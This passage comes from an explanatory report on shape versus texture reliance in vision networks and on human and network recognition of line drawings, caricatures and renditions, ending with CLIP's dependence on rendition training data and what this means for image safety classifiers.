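Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles. A three-by-three grid mostly destroys the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths away fine detail but spares edges. They removed color by converting the image to grayscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. It includes a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer.

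| | Large tiles shuffled | Small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small tiles hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this dependence may have been misread as a texture bias. The small tiles are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than a BagNet's biggest patches, so shuffling them should have done less damage if ResNet-50 worked like a BagNet. However, the artificial edges between tiles may also have lowered its score. Better training more than doubled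 ResNet-50's score on the small tiles, and CLIP came within about three percentage points of people in every column.

But by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling the small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because it destroys more of the picture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They point out that moving an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers the usual measures of preserved shape, although the object is as recognizable as before. Their alternative is to measure how well the 16 categories remain separated after an image has changed. A program describes every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculates

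J = spread between categories ÷ spread within categories

damage = 1 − J after the change ÷ J before the change

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.25. The researchers then compared blur, which weakens texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape after all.

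The reversal is less clear than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the tools, warping images instead of shuffling tiles and using a plain blur instead of a filter that spares edges. In a preliminary comparison without the new scale, four of the five networks already lost more from blur than from warping. Blur removes outlines as well as texture, and at the setting in that comparison it reduced one of the researchers' two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the tools, networks and measurements they chose.

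Another criticism is that the formula for shape bias ignores how often a network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognizing texture. When the researchers compressed networks by storing their numbers at progressively lower precision, shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose, although the networks were getting worse at using both cues.

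The cue-conflict images were also a problem. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the texture in them, agreement between people, corrected for chance, was only 0.29 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.73 for shape. Some of the networks' answers also depended on being limited to 16 categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

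Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate images for shape and texture. They score a network by the position of the correct class in its ranking of all classes:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct class)

If the correct class comes first, second and fourth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 3, or about 0.58. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This share may still depend on the choice of objects, since the researchers picked ten kinds that people know by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people know by texture, such as strawberries. More accurate networks were generally better at using both cues.

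Studies disagree partly because they define texture and shape differently. One study may count the curve of an ear or the edge of a wheel as local shape, while another may include it in an image meant to represent texture. A narrower form of the older finding still holds. Convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training usually follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and they depend heavily on details that fit into a small part of the image. Their design doesn't make either tendency inevitable, and both are much weaker in many newer networks.

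### Whether the parts are in the right place

A shuffled photograph of a cat still contains an eye and a paw, and a network may recognize the cat from those alone. Testing whether it also uses their arrangement requires two images with identical parts and different meanings. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make such pairs. The generator refines one set of 16 square pieces until they form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get about one pair in 81 right.

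The researchers tested 86 models and found large differences between models that do equally well on photographs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, which is trained like CLIP to match images with text, solved 77.8%, although its transformer is the same size and its ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same. ResNet-50 solved 16.7%, and BagNets solved between 1.4% and 5.5%, which confirms that patches alone help little here. The best models came close to the human score.

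Training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but made little or no difference to the anagram score. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture and rely on pieces of outline without learning how the pieces fit together. Across all the models, shape bias explained only about 41% of the variation in the anagram score.

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. When they restricted each patch in the middle layers to information from its immediate neighbors, the anagram score collapsed. The score hardly changed when they instead allowed only information from more distant patches. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened in the network. However, the images are limited to single objects painted in a simple style, in arrangements the generator can produce.

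### Large models and language

Size and training data have both moved encoders closer to people. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their transformer, more than five times as large as any comparable earlier one, matched people's preference for shape over texture better than any previous model. Training with text also seems to help. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, encoders trained this way followed shape more often than standard encoders on a small set of cue-conflict images. This is probably because captions describe what a picture shows and seldom mention its texture, so an encoder that has to match captions gains less from using texture.

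VLMs add a language model that can also influence the answer. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the cue-conflict images to a range of VLMs and asked them to choose the best description from a list. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with about 60% for a CLIP encoder that many of them use. People scored 96%, well above all of these models. At the time, the only models known to match people were classifiers built from image generators.

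The encoder usually passes on information about both shape and texture, and the language model then chooses one. In the few models whose answer probabilities the researchers could read, a single answer received nearly all the probability. In one version of LLaVA, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases. More often, the second most probable answer was a category that appeared nowhere in the image. A confident answer from such a model therefore doesn't show that the evidence in the image was clear.

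Changing the prompt can change whether a model relies on shape or texture, but only to a degree. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also used a language model to search for more effective wording. For one VLM, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias varied between 49% and 72% depending on the prompt, while accuracy stayed about the same. It was easier to push models towards texture than towards shape. People are also hard to steer. When participants in the original experiment were told to ignore shape and name the texture, their shape bias fell only to about 70%.

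These VLMs are now several generations old. *BareBones* (2026) tests somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its test is harsher because it removes all color and surface detail from the image instead of replacing one texture with another.

### From everyday objects to harm

A network's shape bias on cats and clocks is weak evidence of how a safety classifier judges violence or hate. Burgert and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, then weakened one cue at a time. The networks had learned to use whichever cues were useful for their task. Those trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, while those trained on medical images depended more on color and those trained on satellite images more on texture.

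Types of harm probably differ in the same way. The nudity filter of the 1990s relied mostly on skin color and smoothness, and a gore detector can reasonably use the texture of wounds. Greater shape bias would not necessarily improve either. Images that degrade someone for their religion have no typical color or texture, so a detector that relies on surface statistics to find them is more likely to have learned a coincidental pattern in its training photographs.

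A good encoder doesn't guarantee that a safety classifier relies on shape either. Hermann and colleagues found that the later layers of a convolutional network contained more information about shape than the network used in its answers. The small component that turns a CLIP embedding into a safety verdict could likewise ignore shape and rely on blur that its violent training examples happen to share. CLIP's close match with people in the table above was measured on naming 16 kinds of object. A verdict on violence could use different information from the same embedding, so only a test of the complete classifier can show what it uses.

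Recognizing shapes is also not enough to recognize harm. One of the 16 categories in the cue-conflict experiment was "knife". A network with a perfect shape bias would recognize a knife whether its surface looked like steel or fur, but it would give the same answer for a knife on a chopping board and a knife at someone's throat. The anagram test comes closer, because it requires a network to relate the parts of an object to one another, but a scene of humiliation depends on relations between several people. In the cat version of the pavement scene, a network with a perfect shape bias would correctly answer "cat" but leave out the hat, the coat and the laughing crowd.

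## How do people and networks recognize line drawings and caricatures?

A line drawing lacks nearly all the surface statistics of a photograph, including color, shading and grain, yet people see at once that it shows a cat or a kneeling man. Caricatures also deliberately distort shape. Psychologists have studied both for decades to find out what people need in a picture to recognize what it shows, and more recent experiments have tested networks in similar ways.

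### A child raised almost without pictures

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that pictures are a system of symbols, like written language, so perhaps people learn to read drawings as they learn to read words. If so, a drawing of a shoe would mean nothing to someone who had never learned the symbols, and there would be no reason to expect a network trained on photographs to recognize it either.

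Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, tested this idea on one boy. From birth, his parents taught him the names of toys and other solid objects but never named a picture in his hearing. They kept most pictures away from him, but he passed billboards on the highway and a Japanese print on a wall at home, and six times he came across a picture book before someone took it away. At 19 months he began looking for pictures. When he glimpsed a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog", the researchers decided to start the test.

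The experimenters handed the boy 21 cards with line drawings and photographs of familiar things, such as a car, a shoe and a key, and recorded what he said. With one exception, he saw the drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not reuse an answer from the photograph. Two judges who had not been in the room listened to the recordings. They knew how the boy pronounced eight possible names, and had to work out from his words alone which object was on each card. Even counting only the drawings that both judges got right, the probability of doing this well by chance was well under 1%.

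A single child who had seen a few pictures is limited evidence. Hochberg and Brooks accept that a child with no exposure at all might have failed, but they point out that nobody had ever told this boy the name of anything in a picture, which he would have needed if pictures were a code of arbitrary symbols. Later studies fit their conclusion. Sayim and Cavanagh (2011), in *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*, cite experiments in which infants, members of an isolated tribe and chimpanzees recognized line drawings. Viewers do have to learn some conventions of drawing, but the basic ability to see an object in an outline does not seem to require such learning.

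### Naming objects in a tenth of a second

People also recognize drawings quickly. Biederman (1987) describes four experiments he ran with Ju, which they published in full in 1988. Participants saw common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either in professional color photographs or in simple drawings of the main parts. In three experiments they named the object, and in the fourth they said whether it matched a given name. On average they responded 11 milliseconds faster to the photographs, but their error rate was 3.9% higher for photographs. Color did not help, even for objects with a typical color. A banana, for example, gained no more from a color photograph than a chair, which has no typical color.

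The choice of objects may explain part of this result. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993), in *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision*, note that 25 of the 29 objects were manufactured things with distinctive shapes, such as cameras and hairdryers. The photographs may also have been at a disadvantage because viewers had to find the edges, which were already clear in the drawings. Wurm and colleagues instead showed people 21 kinds of food, and people named them faster in color than in grayscale images that matched the color images' brightness at every point.

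Color therefore speeds up the recognition of some things, while outline is enough for others. A gun should be easy to recognize in an ink drawing, but a pool of blood drawn without color could be mistaken for another liquid.

Brain recordings suggest that people do not need a separate system for drawings. People can categorize scenes such as beaches and mountains from line drawings, even though the drawings have very different statistics from photographs. As Ohio State News reports in *What's in a simple line drawing?*, Walther, Chai and colleagues (2011) trained a program to tell from a person's brain activity which type of scene the person was viewing, using only responses to color photographs. The program did just as well on responses to line drawings, although it was far from perfect on either. A later study, *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images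 and Line Drawings*, found that information about an object's category emerges in the brain about as fast for drawings as for color photographs.

### Parts and how they fit together

Some lines in a drawing are more important than others. In Biederman's theory, people recognize an object from a few simple solid parts, such as cylinders, bricks and cones, and from how those parts join. A cup and a pail can both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but the cup's handle is on the side, while the pail's arches over the top.

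Biederman proposed 36 basic parts and estimated that any two of them could join in about 57.6 ways (the number is not whole because one of the relations, whether a part is above, below or beside another, applies to only about 80% of objects). The number of possible objects with two parts is then:

36 × 36 × 57.6 ≈ 74,600

By Irving Biederman's own generous estimate, people know about 30,000 kinds of object, so two or three parts in the right arrangement should be enough to identify most of them.

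To test this, he and his colleagues first removed whole parts from line drawings. They showed 48 people drawings of 36 objects for 100 milliseconds each. Some objects, such as an airplane or a penguin, needed six or nine parts to look complete. People still named these objects correctly almost 90% of the time when the drawings included only three or four of those parts. An airplane, for example, could lose everything except its fuselage and two wings.

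The next experiment kept the parts but erased pieces of the lines. One version had gaps where a viewer could mentally continue the line, such as the middle of a smooth curve. People who saw these drawings for 100 milliseconds made errors on an average of 65%, but they named most of the objects when they had more time. The other version had gaps where two parts met, and the remaining strokes seemed to run together into shapes that were not in the original. The median error rate for these drawings was 100%. Even people who had seen the intact drawings beforehand, and then had five seconds to look at the damaged ones, failed on more than 60% of them.

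Biederman acknowledges that none of these experiments tested his list of 36 parts. They do support the more modest claim that people rely on parts and their arrangement, and can recognize a picture with much of it missing as long as they can still work out both. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* notes that from a very early age, people recognize even very sparse drawings, such as a face made of a circle with two dots or a house made of a square with a triangle. If the dots are moved outside the circle, or the triangle below the square, people no longer see a face or a house, although every mark is still there.

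### Why a line can stand for an object

People recognize objects in line drawings even though real objects do not have black lines around them. Sayim and Cavanagh explain this by the way the brain detects edges. Many neurons in the visual cortex evolved to respond to edges at a particular angle, such as the boundary between a dark table and a pale wall, but they respond just as well to a thin line at the same angle. A drawing of a cube therefore produces much the same pattern of activity as the edges of a real cube.

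Sayim and Cavanagh acknowledge a gap in this account. A photograph also contains edges where a shadow falls across a floor or a face. Tracing every edge often produces an unreadable drawing, because viewers mistake shadow outlines for the outlines of objects. Artists leave those lines out. The brain must also separate object edges from shadow edges at some stage, but nobody had shown where or how.

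Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, proposes that people see a line drawing as if it were a realistic image of a scene under unusual lighting. Suppose that someone painted everything in a scene matte white and lit it only with a lamp at the viewer's position. The brightness of each point would depend on the angle θ between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the viewer:

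brightness = cos θ

When a lamp is at the viewer's position, a patch that faces the viewer has a brightness of 1, a patch turned 60° away has 0.5, and a patch seen edge-on has 0. A white ball in this light is bright in the middle and black at the rim. An artist who can use only black lines can best approximate the ball by tracing the dark rim, which produces a circle. The same procedure on a face or a statue yields most of the lines that artists draw. Shadows are not a problem, because the lamp casts none that the viewer can see.

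A second paper by Hertzmann, *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (2021), adds further objections to the edge account. People can easily tell a thin line from the edge of a dark shape, so the brain does not ignore everything except edges. The account also covers only one plain style of drawing, but people also understand mosaics, dotted drawings and Impressionist paintings, whose edges are nothing like those of a photograph. Edge-based programs are slightly better at predicting where artists put their lines, but Hertzmann replies that where artists draw lines and why viewers understand them are different questions. He accepts that a modified version of the edge account could be true alongside his own. His account also has trouble with some drawings. The inner edges of a cube produce no dark lines under the lighting he assumes, yet people draw them, and he can only suggest that viewers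 learn to interpret these lines or take them for marks on the surface.

Unlike the other account, Hertzmann's implies that any system that interprets photographs well should be able to interpret some drawings without ever having seen one. He tested this informally with a network that estimates how far away each part of a scene is, trained only on photographs and live-action video. It gave plausible answers for some drawings, particularly of streets, but often failed on others. A handful of selected examples cannot show how reliably the ability carries over from photographs to drawings.

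### How exaggeration can help

A plain drawing omits most of the surface but keeps the proportions. A caricature changes the proportions too, and people may recognize it more quickly as a result. Psychologists describe this with a simple formula. If a list of measurements x describes a person's face, and m lists the same measurements for an average face, the caricature c is

c = m + k(x − m)

The difference x − m makes the face distinctive. When k is greater than 1, the formula exaggerates that difference. When k is 1, it returns the original face, and when k is between 0 and 1, it produces an anticaricature, which is closer to the average than the original.

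Suppose that two measurements are enough to describe a face, the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose. The average face has (60, 50) in millimeters, and Anna's has (64, 46), so her eyes are further apart than average and her nose is shorter. With k = 1.5, her caricature is

(60 + 1.5 × 4, 50 + 1.5 × (−4)) = (66, 44)

With k = 0.5, Anna's anticaricature is (62, 48). Her neighbor Beth's face is (62, 50). The table gives the straight-line distance from each picture of Anna to each of the two real faces.

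| Picture of Anna | Measurements | Distance from Anna | Distance from Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticaricature (k = 0.5) | (62, 48) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Accurate drawing (k = 1) | (64, 46) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Caricature (k = 1.5) | (66, 44) | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The caricature and the anticaricature are equally inaccurate. But the anticaricature looks more like Beth than like Anna, whereas nobody would mistake the caricature for Beth.

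*Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) tested whether this matters to people. Brennan had written a program that describes a face with 169 points joined into 37 lines and applies the formula to every point. The researchers used it to draw 18 members of the Stanford psychology department, and 20 graduate students who knew them tried to name the drawings. Each student saw six accurate drawings, six caricatures with k = 1.5 and six anticaricatures with k = 0.5.

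When the students named a drawing correctly, they took an average of 3.2 seconds for caricatures, 6.4 seconds for accurate drawings and 12.3 seconds for anticaricatures, which differ from accurate drawings as much as caricatures do but in the opposite direction. How far a picture departs from its subject is therefore a poor guide to how recognizable it is, because the direction of the change can matter more.

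But the caricatures had an advantage only in speed. The students correctly named 33% of the caricatures, 38% of the accurate drawings and 27% of the anticaricatures, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. All three figures are low, probably because the drawings lacked shading and hair color. When the students picked the best likeness of each person from seven drawings, they chose an exaggeration of only 16% on average (k = 1.16). Stronger caricatures could look impossible, for example with an eye above its eyebrow.

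The advantage also seems to depend on knowing the person. In a second experiment, 20 students who had never met the people in the drawings compared the drawings with photographs and rated their likeness from 1 to 7. The accurate drawings averaged 4.12, the anticaricatures 3.75, and the caricatures (now with k = 1.25) 3.29. This experiment tested likeness rather than speed, so it does not directly contradict the first.

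Rhodes and colleagues considered two explanations. People may remember a face's distinctive features as exaggerated, so that a caricature matches the memory better. Or their memories may be accurate, and a caricature is simply harder to confuse with anyone else, as with Anna and Beth. The researchers leaned towards the first explanation because the advantage disappeared for strangers. The question was still open three decades later, when Bülthoff and Zhao (2019) cited several studies in which people chose caricatures as the best likeness of a familiar face, and several others that point towards anticaricatures.

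### Caricatures in face recognition networks

Networks trained to recognize faces also benefit from caricature. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, studied two such networks. The larger has 101 layers and was trained on about 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. It turns each image into an embedding of 512 numbers, and the cosine similarity between two embeddings indicates whether the images show the same person.

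The test images came from laser scans of 140 heads. The researchers applied the caricature formula to the shape and coloring of each head at five values of k, then rendered the results from five angles under two kinds of lighting, which gave 7,000 images. They measured accuracy as the probability that two images of the same person are more similar than two images of different people, so scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect recognition.

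| Network | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 | k = 1 (original) | k = 1.25 (caricature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smaller | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Both networks recognized the original faces almost perfectly, so caricatures improved their performance only slightly. Performance fell much more as faces approached the average. In the larger network, exaggeration hardly changed the similarity between two images of the same person, but it made images of different people less similar. This is the second of the two explanations that Rhodes and colleagues considered, so a system can benefit from caricature without an exaggerated memory of anyone. This does not show that people's memories work the same way.

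The larger network's embeddings contained a lot of information besides identity. A simple program could read the lighting from them with 95% accuracy and the angle of the head to within about six degrees. With ordinary faces, images of the same person still formed a group. With nearly average faces, which have little distinctive information, the network grouped different people of the same sex together if their images had the same lighting and angle. A safety classifier might behave similarly, relying on content when the harmful detail is prominent and on the look of the image when that detail is subtle.

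These test images were smooth computer renderings with mild exaggeration, not drawings. A newspaper caricature changes both the face and the medium, so a network could handle the exaggeration but still fail to recognize the face because it is drawn in ink.

### An object recognition network on drawings and sketches

In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) tested how recognition changes between photographs, drawings and sketches. They collected photographs of 42 kinds of object and had a professional artist make a drawing and a sketch of each. The drawings kept close to the photographs' outlines but changed the color and texture. The sketches had less detail, and some of their outlines and proportions were wrong. The researchers gave all 126 images to VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014 that had learned from ImageNet photographs. They also asked 480 people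 to name the objects, showing each person only one type of picture.

People named the photographs and the drawings almost equally well and were slightly worse on the sketches. VGG-16 was right on 33 of the 42 photographs (79%), six of the 42 drawings (14%) and one of the 42 sketches (2%). The last two counts are too small to show that sketches were harder for the network than drawings, but it was clearly much worse on drawings than on photographs.

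The failure could have happened at any stage. The network might have lost the object in its first layers, or it might have preserved the object and then misread it at the end. To find out, Singer and colleagues compared the layers' responses in three steps:

1. For one layer, they recorded the responses to all 42 photographs and calculated how different each pair was, for example how different the response to a dog was from the response to a car.
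2. They did the same with the 42 drawings.
3. They checked whether the two sets of differences agreed. If the layer treats a drawn dog and a drawn car as about as different as a photographed dog and a photographed car, and does so for most other pairs, it organizes drawings and photographs in the same way.

The agreement was high in the early and middle layers but fell sharply in the late ones. The network therefore kept much of the information needed to recognize a drawing, but the last layers, which produce the answer, could not use it. This fits Hertzmann's prediction that the ability to interpret photographs partly extends to drawings.

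Singer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the preference for texture that networks showed in the cue-conflict experiments of the previous section. A version of VGG-16 trained on stylized images did better on the drawings, though not on the sketches. A more direct remedy was to train the last layers on about 51,000 drawings, roughly 50 for each ImageNet class, while leaving most earlier layers unchanged. The network then did as well on drawings as on photographs, but it still did poorly on sketches.

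People could name most of the sketches, so the sketches contained enough information to identify the objects. In *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction*, two macaques also identified objects in line drawings and simple sketches with more than 70% accuracy. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted which images the monkeys would find difficult about as well as was possible given how inconsistent their answers were. Networks and primates may therefore misidentify some of the same sketches, even if a network like VGG-16 makes far more mistakes overall.

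VGG-16 is a poor measure of today's gap between networks and people, since CLIP came close to human performance on the altered photographs in the previous section. But hand-drawn sketches also distort proportions and leave parts out, so a model's success on shuffled or smoothed photographs doesn't show that it can recognize objects from a few drawn lines, as the boy in Hochberg and Brooks's experiment did.

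For developers of safety classifiers, the difference between drawings and sketches is the most practical of these results. If a developer retrained the last stage of a classifier on careful ink drawings, it might well flag the ink copy of the pavement scene but pass a quick sketch of it, in which the man's back is too long and the crowd is a row of open mouths. People would understand the sketch as easily as the copy, because the man is still on his knees and the mouths are still turned towards him. The exaggerated mouths might even make the mockery plainer, which is one reason racist cartoonists use caricature.

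## Why do some networks recognize paintings, sketches and distorted images?

VGG-16, which was trained only on photographs, recognized six of the artist's 42 drawings. Some later networks, of which CLIP is the best known, do far better on such pictures. How CLIP does this matters because many safety classifiers use its image encoder. It may have learned what objects look like in a way that carries over to any style, as people seem to do. Or its training images may have included so many paintings and cartoons that it handles them much as it handles photographs. CLIP should do well on cartoons under either explanation, but only under the first should it do well on a style missing from its training data.

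### Test sets of renditions

A rendition is a non-photographic depiction, such as a painting, a sketch or a sculpture. Much of the research on how networks handle renditions uses four test sets that share class names with ImageNet.

In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch. They searched Google Images for black-and-white pictures using "sketch of" and the name of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took 100 results per class, removed unsuitable images by hand and aimed to keep 50, adding flipped or rotated copies when fewer remained. AlexNet named only 12% of the sketches correctly. It labeled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop, which suggests that it sometimes matched a detail and ignored the rest.

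ImageNet-R covers a wider range of styles, including graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected its 30,000 images mainly from Flickr, with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers picked out the results that were renditions of the object, and graduate students checked their selections. The set covers only 200 classes, partly because people depict some objects, such as radiators, much less often than others, such as strawberries. Annotators for the original ImageNet, by contrast, were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings".

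ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Pretraining on about ten times as many labeled photographs only lowered the error on the renditions to 62.8%. Distorting the training photographs helped more. Repainting them in the style of artworks, as in Stylized-ImageNet, lowered the error to 58.5%, and combining two other ways of distorting them lowered it to 53.2%.

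The change of style may not cause all of ResNet-50's extra errors. *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out that the pictures in ImageNet-R also differ from photographs in shape and perspective. For example, a plush elephant differs from a real one in its proportions as well as its skin.

In *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, Salvador and Oberman (2022) avoided this problem by converting ImageNet photographs automatically. A neural network turned them into cartoons, and a simpler image-processing program turned them into colored pencil drawings. Each converted image therefore has a matching photograph. The table gives the accuracy of four of the eight networks they tested.

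| Network | Photographs | Cartoons | Pencil drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |

ResNet-50 lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy on the pencil drawings, while the vision transformer lost about 42%. Better designs and training methods can therefore reduce the drop. But the drawings were converted from photographs and keep their outlines and layout, so these results may not apply to cartoons drawn from imagination.

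### CLIP's smaller drop

CLIP can classify ImageNet objects without training on ImageNet's labels. In this method, called zero-shot classification, a program compares the image's embedding with that of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a banana". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, tested it on seven collections of real-world images that differ from ImageNet, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made about five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%.

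A network that does better on photographs usually does better on other images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. The measure that CLIP's developers used is

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy predicted from the ImageNet score

If ordinary networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 40% on renditions, a network with the same ImageNet accuracy that reaches 65% on renditions has an effective robustness of 25 percentage points. All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet networks.

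Unlike those networks, CLIP learned from captions instead of labels, and its training images were far more numerous and varied. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separated the effects of these differences by training some models with captions and others with labels on the same ImageNet photographs. The models trained with captions were no more robust than the others, and neither group was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Captions alone therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage, which leaves its training images as the likely explanation.

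### Whether CLIP had already learned from such pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues had this suspicion about another network before CLIP existed. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images cut a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, and the researchers could not examine the training images, so they could not tell whether the kinds of images in ImageNet-R were new to the network.

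CLIP raises the same difficulty because OpenAI has not released its training images, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes. CLIP's developers searched the training images for copies of pictures from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1%. They found no overlap with the Hateful Memes images, which are newer than CLIP's training data. However, a search for copies doesn't show whether CLIP trained on other images in the same style, and it could have learned from a million cartoons of dogs without any of them being in a test set.

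Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, answered it by training their own CLIP models on public images. They started from a LAION collection of about 200 million web images, with near-duplicates already removed, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They labeled 19,000 of the images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions.
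2. They used these labels to train two classifiers, one to find natural images and one to find renditions. They set the cut-offs so that 98% of the images each classifier selected from a validation sample were correct.
3. They ran the classifiers on the whole collection. This produced a set of 57 million natural images and a set of 16 million renditions. The other 64% of the collection went into neither.
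4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way. ImageNet-R shrank from 30,000 images to 15,847, and ImageNet-Sketch from about 51,000 to 34,564.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of images.

The cleaning mattered because the test sets did not contain only renditions. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones. A model trained only on natural images got 22.0% right on the original rendition tests but 17.8% on the cleaned ones.

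The next table compares models trained on about 57 million images each. The scores are averages over several cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

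Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled the accuracy on renditions and cost less than one percentage point on natural images. The random web images included roughly 8% to 14% clear renditions, plus many ambiguous pictures, and that was enough for a similar result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues express the loss as a ratio:

relative accuracy = accuracy after training on natural images only ÷ accuracy after training on random web images

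For renditions, the averages in the table give a ratio of 17.8 ÷ 39.6, or about 0.45. The ratio was around 0.4 on most of the individual rendition tests and about 1 or slightly higher on the tests with natural images. These ratios hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had seemed to show the opposite, because CLIP still did well after they removed training images that closely resembled the test images. When they later ran the new classifiers on that reduced collection, they found at least 11 million renditions still in it.

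The model trained on natural images still learned something that carries over to renditions. It scored 17.8% on them, while guessing would be right at most about 0.5% of the time, because the test sets have at least 200 classes before cleaning. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. Like the boy Hochberg and Brooks tested, the model trained on natural images could recognize some drawings with little or no practice on them, but its accuracy fell by more than half from photographs to renditions.

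The natural set may have contained some drawings. Its labeling rules accepted photographs of street signs with a walking figure and of objects with common logos. In a separate sample of LAION images, about 5% of the images that the natural-image classifier selected were not natural. If some drawings remained, CLIP's ability to recognize renditions without earlier examples is even weaker than the table suggests.

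A more serious limitation is size, because the experiment used one fairly small vision transformer and fewer training images than the roughly 400 million OpenAI used for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for larger training sets because the ratio was so stable, but they did not have enough clean images to test this. The experiment is still the best evidence available because it changed the training images while keeping the model design and training method the same. It shows that CLIP's success with renditions depends heavily on training on other renditions.

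### What this means for safety classifiers built on CLIP

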